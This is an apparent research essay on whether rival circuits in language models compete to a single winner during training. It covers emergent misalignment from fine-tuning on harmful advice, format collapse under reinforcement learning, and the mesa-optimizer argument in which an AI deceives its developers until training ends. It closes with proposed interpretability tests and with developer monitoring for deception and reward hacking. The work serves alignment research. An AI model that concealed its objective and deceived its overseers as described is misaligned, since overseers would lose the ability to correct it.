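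Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the transition by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The model became misaligned. They measured how sharply the adapter's path turned by comparing its movement over five steps with its movement over the next five. The path turned sharply near step 200 in the first phase of training, but this turn didn't match the rise in misalignment, and later phases of alternating good and bad advice showed no similar turn. The mismatch isn't conclusive, because the paper seems to compare the path of a rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from rank-32 runs.

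Their experiment also shows that a solution can easily seem to have won permanently when it has not. After only 40 examples of good advice, the model became aligned again, and further bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

### Is the general solution a single thing?

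"General misalignment" may not be a single solution. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, using models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The further a prompt was from the training examples in the original model's internal representations, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. This correlation is somewhat inflated because they averaged prompts in groups and chose the layer with the best correlation, but it still suggests a range of solutions from narrow to broad instead of two alternatives.

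The form of the examples also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, training on medical advice and training on financial advice produced similar internal directions associated with misalignment (cosine similarity 0.77), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

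Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared 8 models and 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways.

Solutions may not compete at all during fine-tuning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that a model stores its features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one also strengthens harmful features close to it. On this account, broad misalignment is a side effect of learning the narrow task. This could also explain the reversion, since the overlap would start to have an effect again once the penalty was gone.

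### Reinforcement learning on a mixture of formats

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text that included three sets of worked problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 gave solutions as code, in recognisably different styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. The researchers then had the models attempt grade-school word problems and applied reinforcement learning, which reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, regardless of format.

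The pretrained models used a mixture of formats. Reinforcement learning quickly made one of them dominant:

| Model and pretraining sets | Before reinforcement learning | Winning format |
|---|---|---|
| 150M, all three sets | Mixture of formats | TinyGSM code |
| 150M, TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | TinyGSM code |
| 150M, TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 code, with a drop in accuracy |
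| 1B, all three sets | Ordinary language rarest, TinyGSM more accurate | Ordinary language |

In most runs, the format that won was the one in which the pretrained model was most accurate, but the last two rows are exceptions. The most common format didn't reliably win either. Two models of different sizes trained on the same data ended up using different formats, so the format that wins in a small model may not win in a large one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language.

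The training method also affected how completely one format took over. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the 150M model still gave some answers in ordinary language and was about as accurate. Another method, which repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on its own correct answers, caused only a mild shift towards one format.

Larger pretrained models show similar shifts. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math moved from code to ordinary language during reinforcement learning. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, but code had been more accurate on one of the test sets. The shift also depends on the reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewarding correct answers reduced Qwen2.5-7B's use of code, while random rewards had little effect. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, random rewards raised accuracy on one benchmark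 by 21.4 points, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The review lists amplified code-style reasoning as one of three competing explanations.

### Why sampling favours a leader

Reinforcement learning can produce a winner even when the competitors are equally good, because it can reinforce only the answers that the model happens to produce. Nguyen and colleagues show this with a simple softmax model. Suppose a model gives correct answers in format A with probability $p_A$, correct answers in format B with probability $p_B$, and wrong answers with probability $w$. The average push on each format's logit is then

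$$p_A w \quad\text{and}\quad p_B w.$$

If format A starts with probability 0.4, format B with 0.2 and wrong answers with 0.4, training reinforces A twice as strongly as B. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the ratio of A to B has grown from 2:1 to about 8:1, even though both formats earn the same reward. By contrast, two circuits that compete to reduce the remaining error keep their original ratio if they have the same learning rate.

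An intervention supports this explanation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on problems with several correct solutions, and its correct answers became less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. They then saved one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally. This improved both variety and accuracy across three model sizes, so the solutions that ordinary training lost were not simply worse.

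They also tested seven leading commercial and open models, whose correct answers were highly concentrated. GPT-5.6 Sol solved each of 128 graph-colouring problems in all eight attempts, but two correct answers to the same problem were identical 95.1% of the time. Without earlier checkpoints, we can't tell whether reinforcement learning removed the alternatives.

### What carries over to pretraining

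Pretraining has the opposite effect on answer formats from reinforcement learning. If 30% of the worked solutions in the training text are code, the average gradient pushes the model's probability of using code toward 0.3. Examples in the text keep supporting a rare format even if the model almost never produces it. This is why the pretrained models in *Echo Chamber* still used several formats, and we shouldn't expect pretraining to eliminate them the way reinforcement learning did.

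This doesn't rule out competition between circuits that produce the same text. Two formats may share the circuits that do the arithmetic, and a small change in the first few tokens can decide which format the model uses for the whole answer. The losing format's circuits could remain almost intact. Researchers could check this by starting an answer in that format and seeing whether the model can still finish it correctly.

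The misalignment experiments are closer to competition between internal solutions, but they recreate some of the conditions of a small network. All the training examples came from one field, so little in the data favoured the narrow solution. In pretraining, text from other fields would increase the loss of a solution that behaved badly everywhere, much as the KL penalty did. The adapters also sat in a single layer. A rank-1 adapter has little room for two solutions at once, although the same result at rank 32 makes this explanation less likely.

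These experiments are evidence against the idea that size and redundancy always protect a losing solution. Without any new examples, a large pretrained model stopped using a narrow solution that already worked. To test whether pretraining has the same effect, researchers could add bad medical advice to the pretraining text, force the narrow solution with a penalty, and then remove the penalty while the model continued to learn from everything else.

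## Would training amplify an optimizing circuit?

Whether competition produces a single winner matters most for mesa-optimizers, which search for actions or outputs that score well on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term and gave a reason to expect them. Some tasks need a very complex policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a procedure for finding good actions can be much simpler than a list of them. In chess, for example, a short program that searches through possible moves can choose one in any position, while a table of the best move for every position would be impossibly long.

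In the grokking experiments, a compact rule replaced a large store of memorised answers, which seems to show how training could act on a preference for compact solutions. If an optimizing circuit could replace memorised behaviour in the same way, it might start out minor and end up controlling a large model.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument concerns a hypothetical agent that has memorized a very complex policy through reinforcement learning in a richly structured environment and then continues training.

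1. *A general optimizer is simpler than the memorised policy.* It works out good actions from regularities in the environment, so the model doesn't have to store them.
2. *The optimizer first handles a few easy cases.* In these cases, it chooses the same actions as the memorised policy.
3. *Each case it takes over makes the model simpler.* The model no longer needs the stored actions for that case.
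4. *Training therefore hands it more cases*, until it controls the whole task.
5. *Training fixes its objective only where it was tested.* If every training maze has a green exit, "reach the exit" and "reach something green" lead to the same actions, and either could be the objective.

The second premise depends on the existence claim, that rival circuits for one behaviour arise in large models. The third and fourth depend on the shift claim, that training moves strength towards the circuit with a measurable advantage, in this case simplicity. The last part of the fourth also depends on the single-winner claim. The first and fifth don't depend on transfer, because an optimizer could be simpler than a memorised policy even if it never formed, and its objective could be wrong whether or not it has rivals.

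The argument further claims that an optimizer performing far better than the other circuits has computation to spare, and could use it to predict how training will change it. It might then deceive its developers by behaving as they want until training ends. This step requires a large lead over the other circuits, so it depends heavily on the fourth premise.

### The first takeover is the most expensive

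The second and third premises don't fit together easily. Let $M(S)$ be the complexity of the memorised policy for a set of situations $S$, $D(S)$ the complexity of recognising those situations, and $C$ the complexity of the optimizer. Handing $S$ to the optimizer simplifies the model only if

$$M(S) > C + D(S).$$

Once the model contains the optimizer, the optimizer can take over another set of situations $S'$ whenever $M(S') > D(S')$, so later takeovers are much easier. But the first takeover has to be large. Suppose the optimizer adds 100 units of complexity, and each situation takes 1 unit to memorise and 0.2 to recognise. The optimizer must then take over more than 125 situations to make the model simpler, and handling only a few easy cases would make it more complex.

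The model might avoid this problem if it already has most of an optimizer's parts. For instance, a circuit that predicts what will happen next is useful even without search, and an optimizer could reuse it. An optimizer could also grow by correcting the old policy's mistakes, in which case it wouldn't have to make the model simpler at first.

However, gradient descent strengthens a circuit only if a small increase helps immediately, not by comparing total losses. Weight decay could therefore keep a weak optimizer near zero, as it can with weak circuits in Varma and colleagues' theorem.

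### Does grokking supply a mechanism?

One objection is that grokking experiments differ too much from language-model training to explain how training would amplify an optimizing circuit. A language model sees most of its text only about once, so it may never build the huge memorised policy that the circuit is supposed to replace. If the circuit would instead replace heuristics that already work on new inputs, the saving is much smaller.

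The same critic accepts the weaker claim that, given enough data, weight decay, dropout and the biases of gradient descent favour simple solutions that generalise. Such solutions often exist among a network's possible parameter settings, but they succeed only when many parts work together.

This makes an optimizer in a large model possible, but it doesn't show that one would take over. The need for many aligned parts is also a problem for the second premise. A search procedure needs parts that propose options, predict their results and compare them. If one is missing, the others may not help even in an easy case.

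### Search has to fit a compute budget

Under the first premise, a short program counts as simple however long it takes to run. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, argues that this is the wrong measure for a neural network. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is sorted, is a very short program but an extremely slow one. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and computation used for search can't be used for a better direct policy. Vendrov adds that gradient descent favours small parameters, which is different from favouring short descriptions. A commenter replied that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible parameters, which would make them easier to find, but they didn't resolve the disagreement.

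A network's depth could tightly limit how many options an optimizer can evaluate in sequence. If evaluating one option takes five layers, a 50-layer network can evaluate at most ten before it produces a token. Evaluating several at once for the same token would require several copies of the evaluator, which would make the optimizer less compact.

Vendrov expects search to be more likely in environments with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, may be a similar case. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a Sokoban agent forms plans internally, and that changing the plans changes its behaviour. The agent's planning resembles a search forward from the current position and backward from the goal. The agent is a recurrent network, which can apply the same layers repeatedly. The result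 shows that reinforcement learning can produce a planner, but not that the planner grew by displacing a memorised policy.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied to Vendrov that search means taking in a problem from a broad class and returning a plan that solves it, which doesn't require checking large numbers of options. Such a procedure can make its own shortcuts by temporarily ignoring some constraints. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls to estimate the distance to the exit as a straight line, then use that estimate to decide where to explore. The same method works for many goals, so a general optimizer wouldn't need a separate set of heuristics for each one.

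Wentworth's second argument is that search is recursive. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can use the same procedure to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Vendrov added both arguments to his list of caveats and became substantially more inclined to expect inner search, though he noted that the recursion argument applies to recurrent networks and not to ordinary transformers.

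They disagree partly about what "search" means. Vendrov reserves the word for methods that evaluate many candidates, and doesn't consider human problem-solving very search-like. Wentworth's definition is the relevant one for the takeover argument, because a system that finds efficient plans for the wrong objective is dangerous even if it checks few options.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, can also use more computation per answer, because they write out long chains of reasoning first and each new token gives them another pass through the layers. Their training includes reinforcement learning, which made one answer format dominant in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. The takeover argument may therefore fit reinforcement learning better than pretraining. But when a model searches by writing out its options, part of the search happens in the text, and the circuits inside the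 model may only propose and judge single steps.

### One optimizer across many subtasks

A language model learns many subtasks, such as continuing a chess game, planning a trip and debugging a program. This variety could preserve specialised heuristics or help a general optimizer replace them.

Heuristics have the advantage if they form first. Once a chess heuristic predicts most moves correctly, little error remains on chess games to strengthen an optimizer. Progress on journeys or programs removes none of the error on chess, so it doesn't weaken the chess heuristic, and each heuristic can survive in its own area.

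A general optimizer has the advantage if it becomes useful early, because it gets a learning signal from every subtask it helps with. Saxe and colleagues showed the same effect for shared pathways in their simplified networks. Suppose there are 100 subtasks, and on each one the optimizer gets a twentieth of the signal that a specialised heuristic gets. Its total signal is then five times that of any single heuristic. But if heuristics have already solved 95 of the subtasks, only the other five still provide the optimizer with a signal. Its total is then a quarter of what a heuristic gets on an unsolved subtask, so the order in which circuits form could decide the outcome.

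The optimizer can get this signal only if the subtasks use the same circuit. The model would have to translate a chess position and a travel problem into a common form, and translate the plans back. In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) expect models not to do this. They predict that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could in principle handle both. Finding one planning circuit that mattered for both games would count against this prediction and make the takeover argument more plausible.

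### Search mixed with heuristics

Hobbhahn and Peigné doubt that there would be a separate optimizer to amplify. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster relies on heuristics that came partly from years of slower search, so the move reflects optimization even if almost none happens in that second. Similarly, a network might combine heuristics with fragments of search. Their main reason for doubting a separate optimizer is that a standard transformer can't run the same module repeatedly in one pass, so it would need similar machinery in several layers, which wastes space. However, the duplication may be worthwhile in a large network if the search helps with enough tasks.

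They think the ability to optimize would grow gradually, with no moment when an optimizer takes over. They also expect findings about search in toy models to transfer poorly, because search in a large model would be messier and more varied.

The toy experiments on competition can't settle whether training would amplify an optimizing circuit, because they didn't include a goal-directed optimizer. In clock-face addition, sparse parity, character labelling and the three-layer induction models, the competing circuits stored answers, calculated them by a rule or copied earlier tokens. The closest case is linear regression from examples in the prompt, one of the tasks Wurgaft and colleagues used. Some researchers think transformers solve such tasks with something like gradient descent inside the network, which would be a form of search, but others find the evidence inconclusive. Even if transformers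 do work this way, the search would only be for the rule that best fits the examples.

An optimizer might compete differently from these circuits. A memorising circuit for addition always gives the same output for a given sum, whereas an optimizer's output also depends on its objective and its predictions about the world. An error in either could make the optimizer lose to a simple heuristic on cases it should handle better.

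### What a partial share can still decide

If optimizers and heuristics coexist, the last part of the argument's fourth premise fails. Finding an optimizer in a model would no longer show that the optimizer controls the model's behaviour, because heuristics could outweigh it in many situations, including new ones. The optimizer would also have a smaller advantage over competing circuits, and so less spare computation for the kind of deception the argument is about.

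The fifth premise still holds, and a circuit that supplies a small share of the logits can still decide some outputs. Suppose the heuristics give one action a logit of 4.0 and another 3.8, and the optimizer adds 0.3 to the second. The second action now has the higher logit, at 4.1, although the optimizer supplies only about 7% of it.

Planning in language models shows a similar pattern. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate the word "accountant" to continue with "an" instead of the more common "a". All the models were usually right when the correct word was "a", but only the largest was reliable when it was "an", with more than 80% correct.

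Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represent the upcoming word. Switching these features off hurt performance when the right answer was "an", and amplifying them fivefold greatly improved performance on the "an" cases that models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a". The features carried only a small part of the total influence on the output, but they mattered when the model's default was wrong.

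Anticipating one word is much simpler than optimizing because it doesn't require the model to compare options against an objective. But if an optimizer had the same role, it would matter most in unusual situations, where heuristics fail. Training would have tested its objective on few such cases, so we could be less certain of the objective than if the optimizer controlled all of the model's behavior.

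A model can also both plan and improvise within one answer. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tested whether Gemma-2-2B prepares for a later token or improvises one token at a time. They counted a feature as planning if it represented a later token and suppressing it changed both the next token and the path to the later one. On programming problems, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. When it wrote code to sort pairs by their second element, it added a comma because it was already preparing for the "1" that selects that element. When they suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed.

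The version of the model without instruction tuning also planned, but less effectively. It solved the problems that needed only improvisation and did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines existing planning. They analysed only problems that the tuned model could solve, which was bound to make the other version look worse overall, but that alone doesn't explain why it failed on the planning problems. Further training seems to have strengthened planning without eliminating improvisation.

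## What evidence from frontier-scale models would settle the question?

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure two circuits for the same behaviour while a large model trains. They have done parts of this in language models with up to a few billion parameters. The five tests below would help distinguish winner-take-all competition from coexistence and from cooperation, in which one circuit helps another form.

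| Test | What to measure | Winner-take-all predicts | Coexistence predicts | Cooperation predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking: follow two circuits across checkpoints | Each circuit's share of the output | One share rises to nearly all, the other falls to nearly nothing | Both shares level off well above zero | One circuit grows faster once the other has formed |
| Suppression: hold back the leading circuit during training | The rival's strength, compared with an ordinary run | The rival grows and takes over | The rival changes little | The rival forms late, stays weak or fails |
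| Data reduction: continue training on fewer distinct examples | Each circuit's share at each number of examples | One circuit replaces the other near a critical number | The shares change gradually | Both circuits weaken together |
| Repeated seeds: train again from different random starting values | The leading circuit and its share in each run | One circuit dominates every run, though perhaps not always the same one | Every run keeps a mixture | Runs with a strong first circuit also have a strong second one |
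| Size comparison: repeat in larger models | The runner-up's share at each size | The share stays near zero or shrinks towards it | The share holds steady or grows | Suppressing one circuit harms the other at every size |

The same model can show more than one of these outcomes. In the character network of Singh and colleagues, a recall circuit helped matching develop while it was partly formed but prevented it once finished. The tests therefore have to cover as much of training as possible. Supporting the single-winner claim also requires the same circuit to win with different seeds, since otherwise chance may have decided the outcome.

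### Following two circuits through training

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked two opposing mechanisms in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John had lunch, John handed a book to" with the name that appears only once. They got worse at this early in training. At step 2,000, the smallest model preferred the correct name on only 32% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling.

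One cause was a set of attention heads that copy the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with their average outputs on sentences without a repeated name, all three models shifted toward the correct name. Each finished model also has a head that attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for "John". In the smallest model, this head gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Putting the head's final parameters into the early version of each model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preferences in the smallest model, and 68% and 41% in the two larger ones.

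The balance between the two mechanisms clearly shifted, but the suppressing head cancels the copying heads' effect rather than providing a competing way to produce "Mary". It may even depend on the copying heads, since lowering a name's logit only helps if something has raised it. Dahiya and Blondin mention this possibility and note that testing it would mean changing the data or intervening during training.

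Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked the same task in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They identified the algorithm in the finished model, then measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step at earlier checkpoints. The results stayed stable even as individual heads changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. But these measurements began only once all the parts of the final circuit were present, so they would miss a competing circuit that had already faded.

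Tracking would be easier with a method that recognises the same feature at different checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained a single dictionary of features on several checkpoints and estimated how much each feature affected grammatical choices at each checkpoint. In Pythia-1B, a feature that detects "man" had 52% of its total effect across checkpoints at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. A researcher who stopped at 4 billion tokens would have concluded that this feature had lost. These percentages only compare a feature's effect at one checkpoint with its effect at others, so a tracking test would also need to compare its effect with its rival's.

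### Suppressing the leader

Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention in BERT, which fills in hidden words. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar experiment on models that predict the next token. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens. In one version, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens, though the model still read them as context.

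The change greatly weakened copying. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% in ordinary training. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely changed accuracy.

This comes close to the experiment that Yin and Steinhardt proposed on induction heads and function-vector heads. Şahin and colleagues tested the models on 34 tasks whose answers can't be copied from the prompt, such as giving Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. The model with weak copying averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model, and both learned these tasks at about the same time. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered. Strong induction heads therefore seem neither necessary for function-vector heads to form nor a serious obstacle to them.

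One result looks more like competition. When the examples in the prompt never contained the correct answer, the model with weak copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The ordinary model may have copied wrong answers from the prompt. In that case, the two mechanisms interfere when the model answers, even if neither slowed the other's growth in training. Researchers could check this by ablating the induction heads in the ordinary model after training. If its score rose to about 22%, interference would explain the difference.

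The suppression was incomplete, and the main results come from one run of each kind. The loss was averaged over fewer tokens, so each remaining token counted about 1.5 times as much, which could have strengthened other circuits. The control with random tokens ran for only 5,000 steps. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### Fewer examples, more seeds, more sizes

The data-reduction test would check whether a language model ungroks, meaning that it returns to memorising when its training set shrinks. The remaining examples would have to repeat, because storing an answer only helps if the question comes up again. The total amount of practice should also stay the same, because less practice alone might make the model worse. For example, researchers could compare 1,000 addition problems shown 100 times each with 100 problems shown 1,000 times each. They would need to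 measure both accuracy and each circuit's share of the logits.

The main resource for comparing repeated seeds is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds nine training runs for each of five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Of the 50 runs, including the originals, only two had unusual final accuracy. Agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with similar accuracy could therefore have different circuits, but van der Wal and colleagues didn't look for them.

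Dahiya and Blondin found the early drop in accuracy in all nine of the new 160-million-parameter runs. They also found that suppression developed late in two separately trained GPT-2 models, but in a different head in each. A seed test should therefore count algorithms instead of heads. It also needs many runs, because a competing algorithm that wins in 10% of runs has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of winning in none of ten.

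Comparisons across model sizes are the most advanced evidence so far, but few studies measure a weaker competing circuit. Dahiya and Blondin saw related reversals in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, but identified both sets of heads only in models with up to 1 billion. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks suppression on the same task during training at four sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, without intervening on the models. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had larger and generally steadier circuits. However, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, so they could have missed a competing circuit that supplied up to 20%.

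Yin and Steinhardt compared two mechanisms that models use to learn tasks from examples. Function-vector heads contributed more than the other mechanism, and their lead grew with model size, as expected if competition between circuits is winner-take-all.

### Working through two-digit addition

For example, a full suppression test on addition would start by choosing circuits that could replace each other. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons for each digit of the answer, and *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) finds that some layers mainly estimate the size of the answer while others work out properties such as whether it is even. These parts complement each other, so training favors keeping them all. A better pair to test would be recall of stored answers and calculation, since either can supply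 the whole answer.

There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers. Researchers could remove 1,000 of them at random from the training text, in both orders (36 + 59 and 59 + 36). The model would train repeatedly on the rest. It would have no stored answers for the removed sums, so its performance on them would reflect calculation alone.

The researchers would then measure how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the average logit of the other possible answers. Suppose this margin is 10 on practised sums and 8 on reserved ones. Stored answers would then contribute roughly 2, or 20% of the margin on practised sums. This is only an estimate, because calculation might also work better on practised sums. The researchers could also delete the circular representations of numbers found in language models. If the model calculates with these, it should then fail on reserved sums but still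 get some practised ones right.

If calculation leads in the ordinary run, researchers would train the model again from the same starting values, deleting the circles throughout training. Storage's contribution would rise from 2 towards 10 under winner-take-all, stay near 2 under coexistence, and fall below 2 under cooperation. If performance on reserved sums recovered, the model would have found another way to calculate, and that method would be the rival to study.

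Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Deleting the same number of random directions in a third run would show how much of the change comes from general damage. Deleting the circles from the finished ordinary model, without retraining, would show how much comes from self-repair. The researchers could also stop the suppression and keep training. If calculation became dominant again and storage shrank to almost nothing, that would be strong evidence for a single winner in this behaviour. If storage stayed dominant, the outcome would have depended on the order in which the circuits formed.

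Training a small model on addition alone would take less compute but might produce different circuits. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on addition relied only on estimates of size and were less accurate. Giving such a model a pretrained model's number representations restored its performance.

### Finding the circuits and dating them

Every test relies on identifying the circuits correctly, but Li and Subramani found that two automatic methods can select largely different components for the same task. Researchers can check the results without relying on either method by using inputs on which the competing circuits should give different answers, such as the reserved sums.

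It is also difficult to tell when a circuit formed. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can represent an answer before its output reveals it, because the final matrix, which turns the model's internal representation into logits, also has to be trained. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". Applying the final matrix from the end of training to the same internal representation made "are" score higher than "is".

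In Pythia, this matrix reorganises between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. The 1-billion-parameter model reaches its low point on the name task at step 1,000, within that period. The matrix may therefore cause some of the drop, although transplanting a single head recovered much of the lost performance. A tracking test should measure circuits with both the original matrix and the final one.

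### What open models allow

Intermediate checkpoints are much rarer than finished models (*Learning is Forgetting*, 2026). The original Pythia and PolyPythias are the best documented for these tests. *OLMo* (2024) describes releasing more than 500 checkpoints, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models of up to 32 billion parameters with public checkpoints, data and code. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) gives token counts for several public checkpoints, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints from all three stages of Olmo 3's training.

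| Models | Parameters | Amount of training | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 300B tokens | 154 per model |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, nine extra runs at each of five sizes | 300B tokens | About 7,000 in total |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | At least 3.1T tokens for the 1B model | More than 500, every 1,000 steps |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | Up to 6T tokens | Throughout training |
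| Olmo 3 | 7B and 32B | 1.4 million steps in the first stage | From all three stages |
| OLMoE | 7B, mixture of experts | At least 1.1 million steps | Ten used by Li and colleagues |
| Amber | 7B | 1.3T tokens | At intervals through training |
| SmolLM2 | Up to 1.7B | 11T tokens for the largest | Start comparatively late |

Larger models with longer training aren't always better for tracking how circuits form. OLMo-1B's first checkpoint after the start of training comes at step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens. Most Pythia models form induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, so OLMo-1B's checkpoint may come too late to show how these heads formed. Pythia has 11 checkpoints from the first 512 steps, so it is more useful for studying circuits that form early.

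As of December 2026, researchers could run the tracking test on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion. Pythia also suits the size comparison because its models were trained on the same data. Researchers could run the seed test without new training on models with up to 410 million parameters. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues report that those models' checkpoints aren't public. Data reduction could start from any finished open model.

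Testing suppression requires new training runs, and the GPU time they take rises quickly with model size and token count. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports training speeds of 7,700 tokens per second per GPU for its 7-billion-parameter model and 1,960 for its 32-billion-parameter model. At those speeds, one run on 41.7 billion tokens, the amount Şahin and colleagues used, would take about 1,500 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 5,900 for the larger. The addition experiment needs three runs, so repeating it with five seeds would take about 23,000 GPU-hours for the smaller model or 89,000 for the larger. A single run of the 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens would take about 850,000 GPU-hours.

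### The gap to frontier models

Results from models with 1 billion to about 30 billion parameters would show a trend, but the trend could change in larger models. Suppose a runner-up circuit supplies 20% of the output in a 1-billion-parameter model and 10% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Those two measurements fit a share that halves with every 32-fold increase in size, reaching 5% at about 1 trillion parameters, but they also fit a share that levels off at 10%.

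Extending the findings to more complex behaviour is harder than extending them to larger models. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can learn, and they warn that more complex tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. The arguments about mesa-optimizers concern long-range planning, which smaller models may do poorly or not at all. Frontier models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, which can favour one circuit even when pretraining has kept several.

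Outside researchers can't run these tests on closed models because they don't have the checkpoints, but Anthropic has published some work on the internals of its models. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take a dictionary of a model's features from before fine-tuning and adapt it to the fine-tuned model to see how the features change. They describe the results as preliminary. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports using interpretability tools in its evaluations for the first time.

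Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on monitoring the model's internal activity during reinforcement learning and on the effects of post-training. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and monitored them using features linked to concepts such as deception and reward hacking.

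Anthropic therefore already has some of the tools for a tracking test. But monitoring that begins after pretraining can't show which circuits pretraining eliminated, and a feature can become more active without a competing one becoming weaker. A developer could run the test internally and publish the test inputs and each circuit's share at a series of pretraining checkpoints, without releasing the model. Other researchers could then run the same inputs on open models and check whether the trend across those models continues at the frontier.
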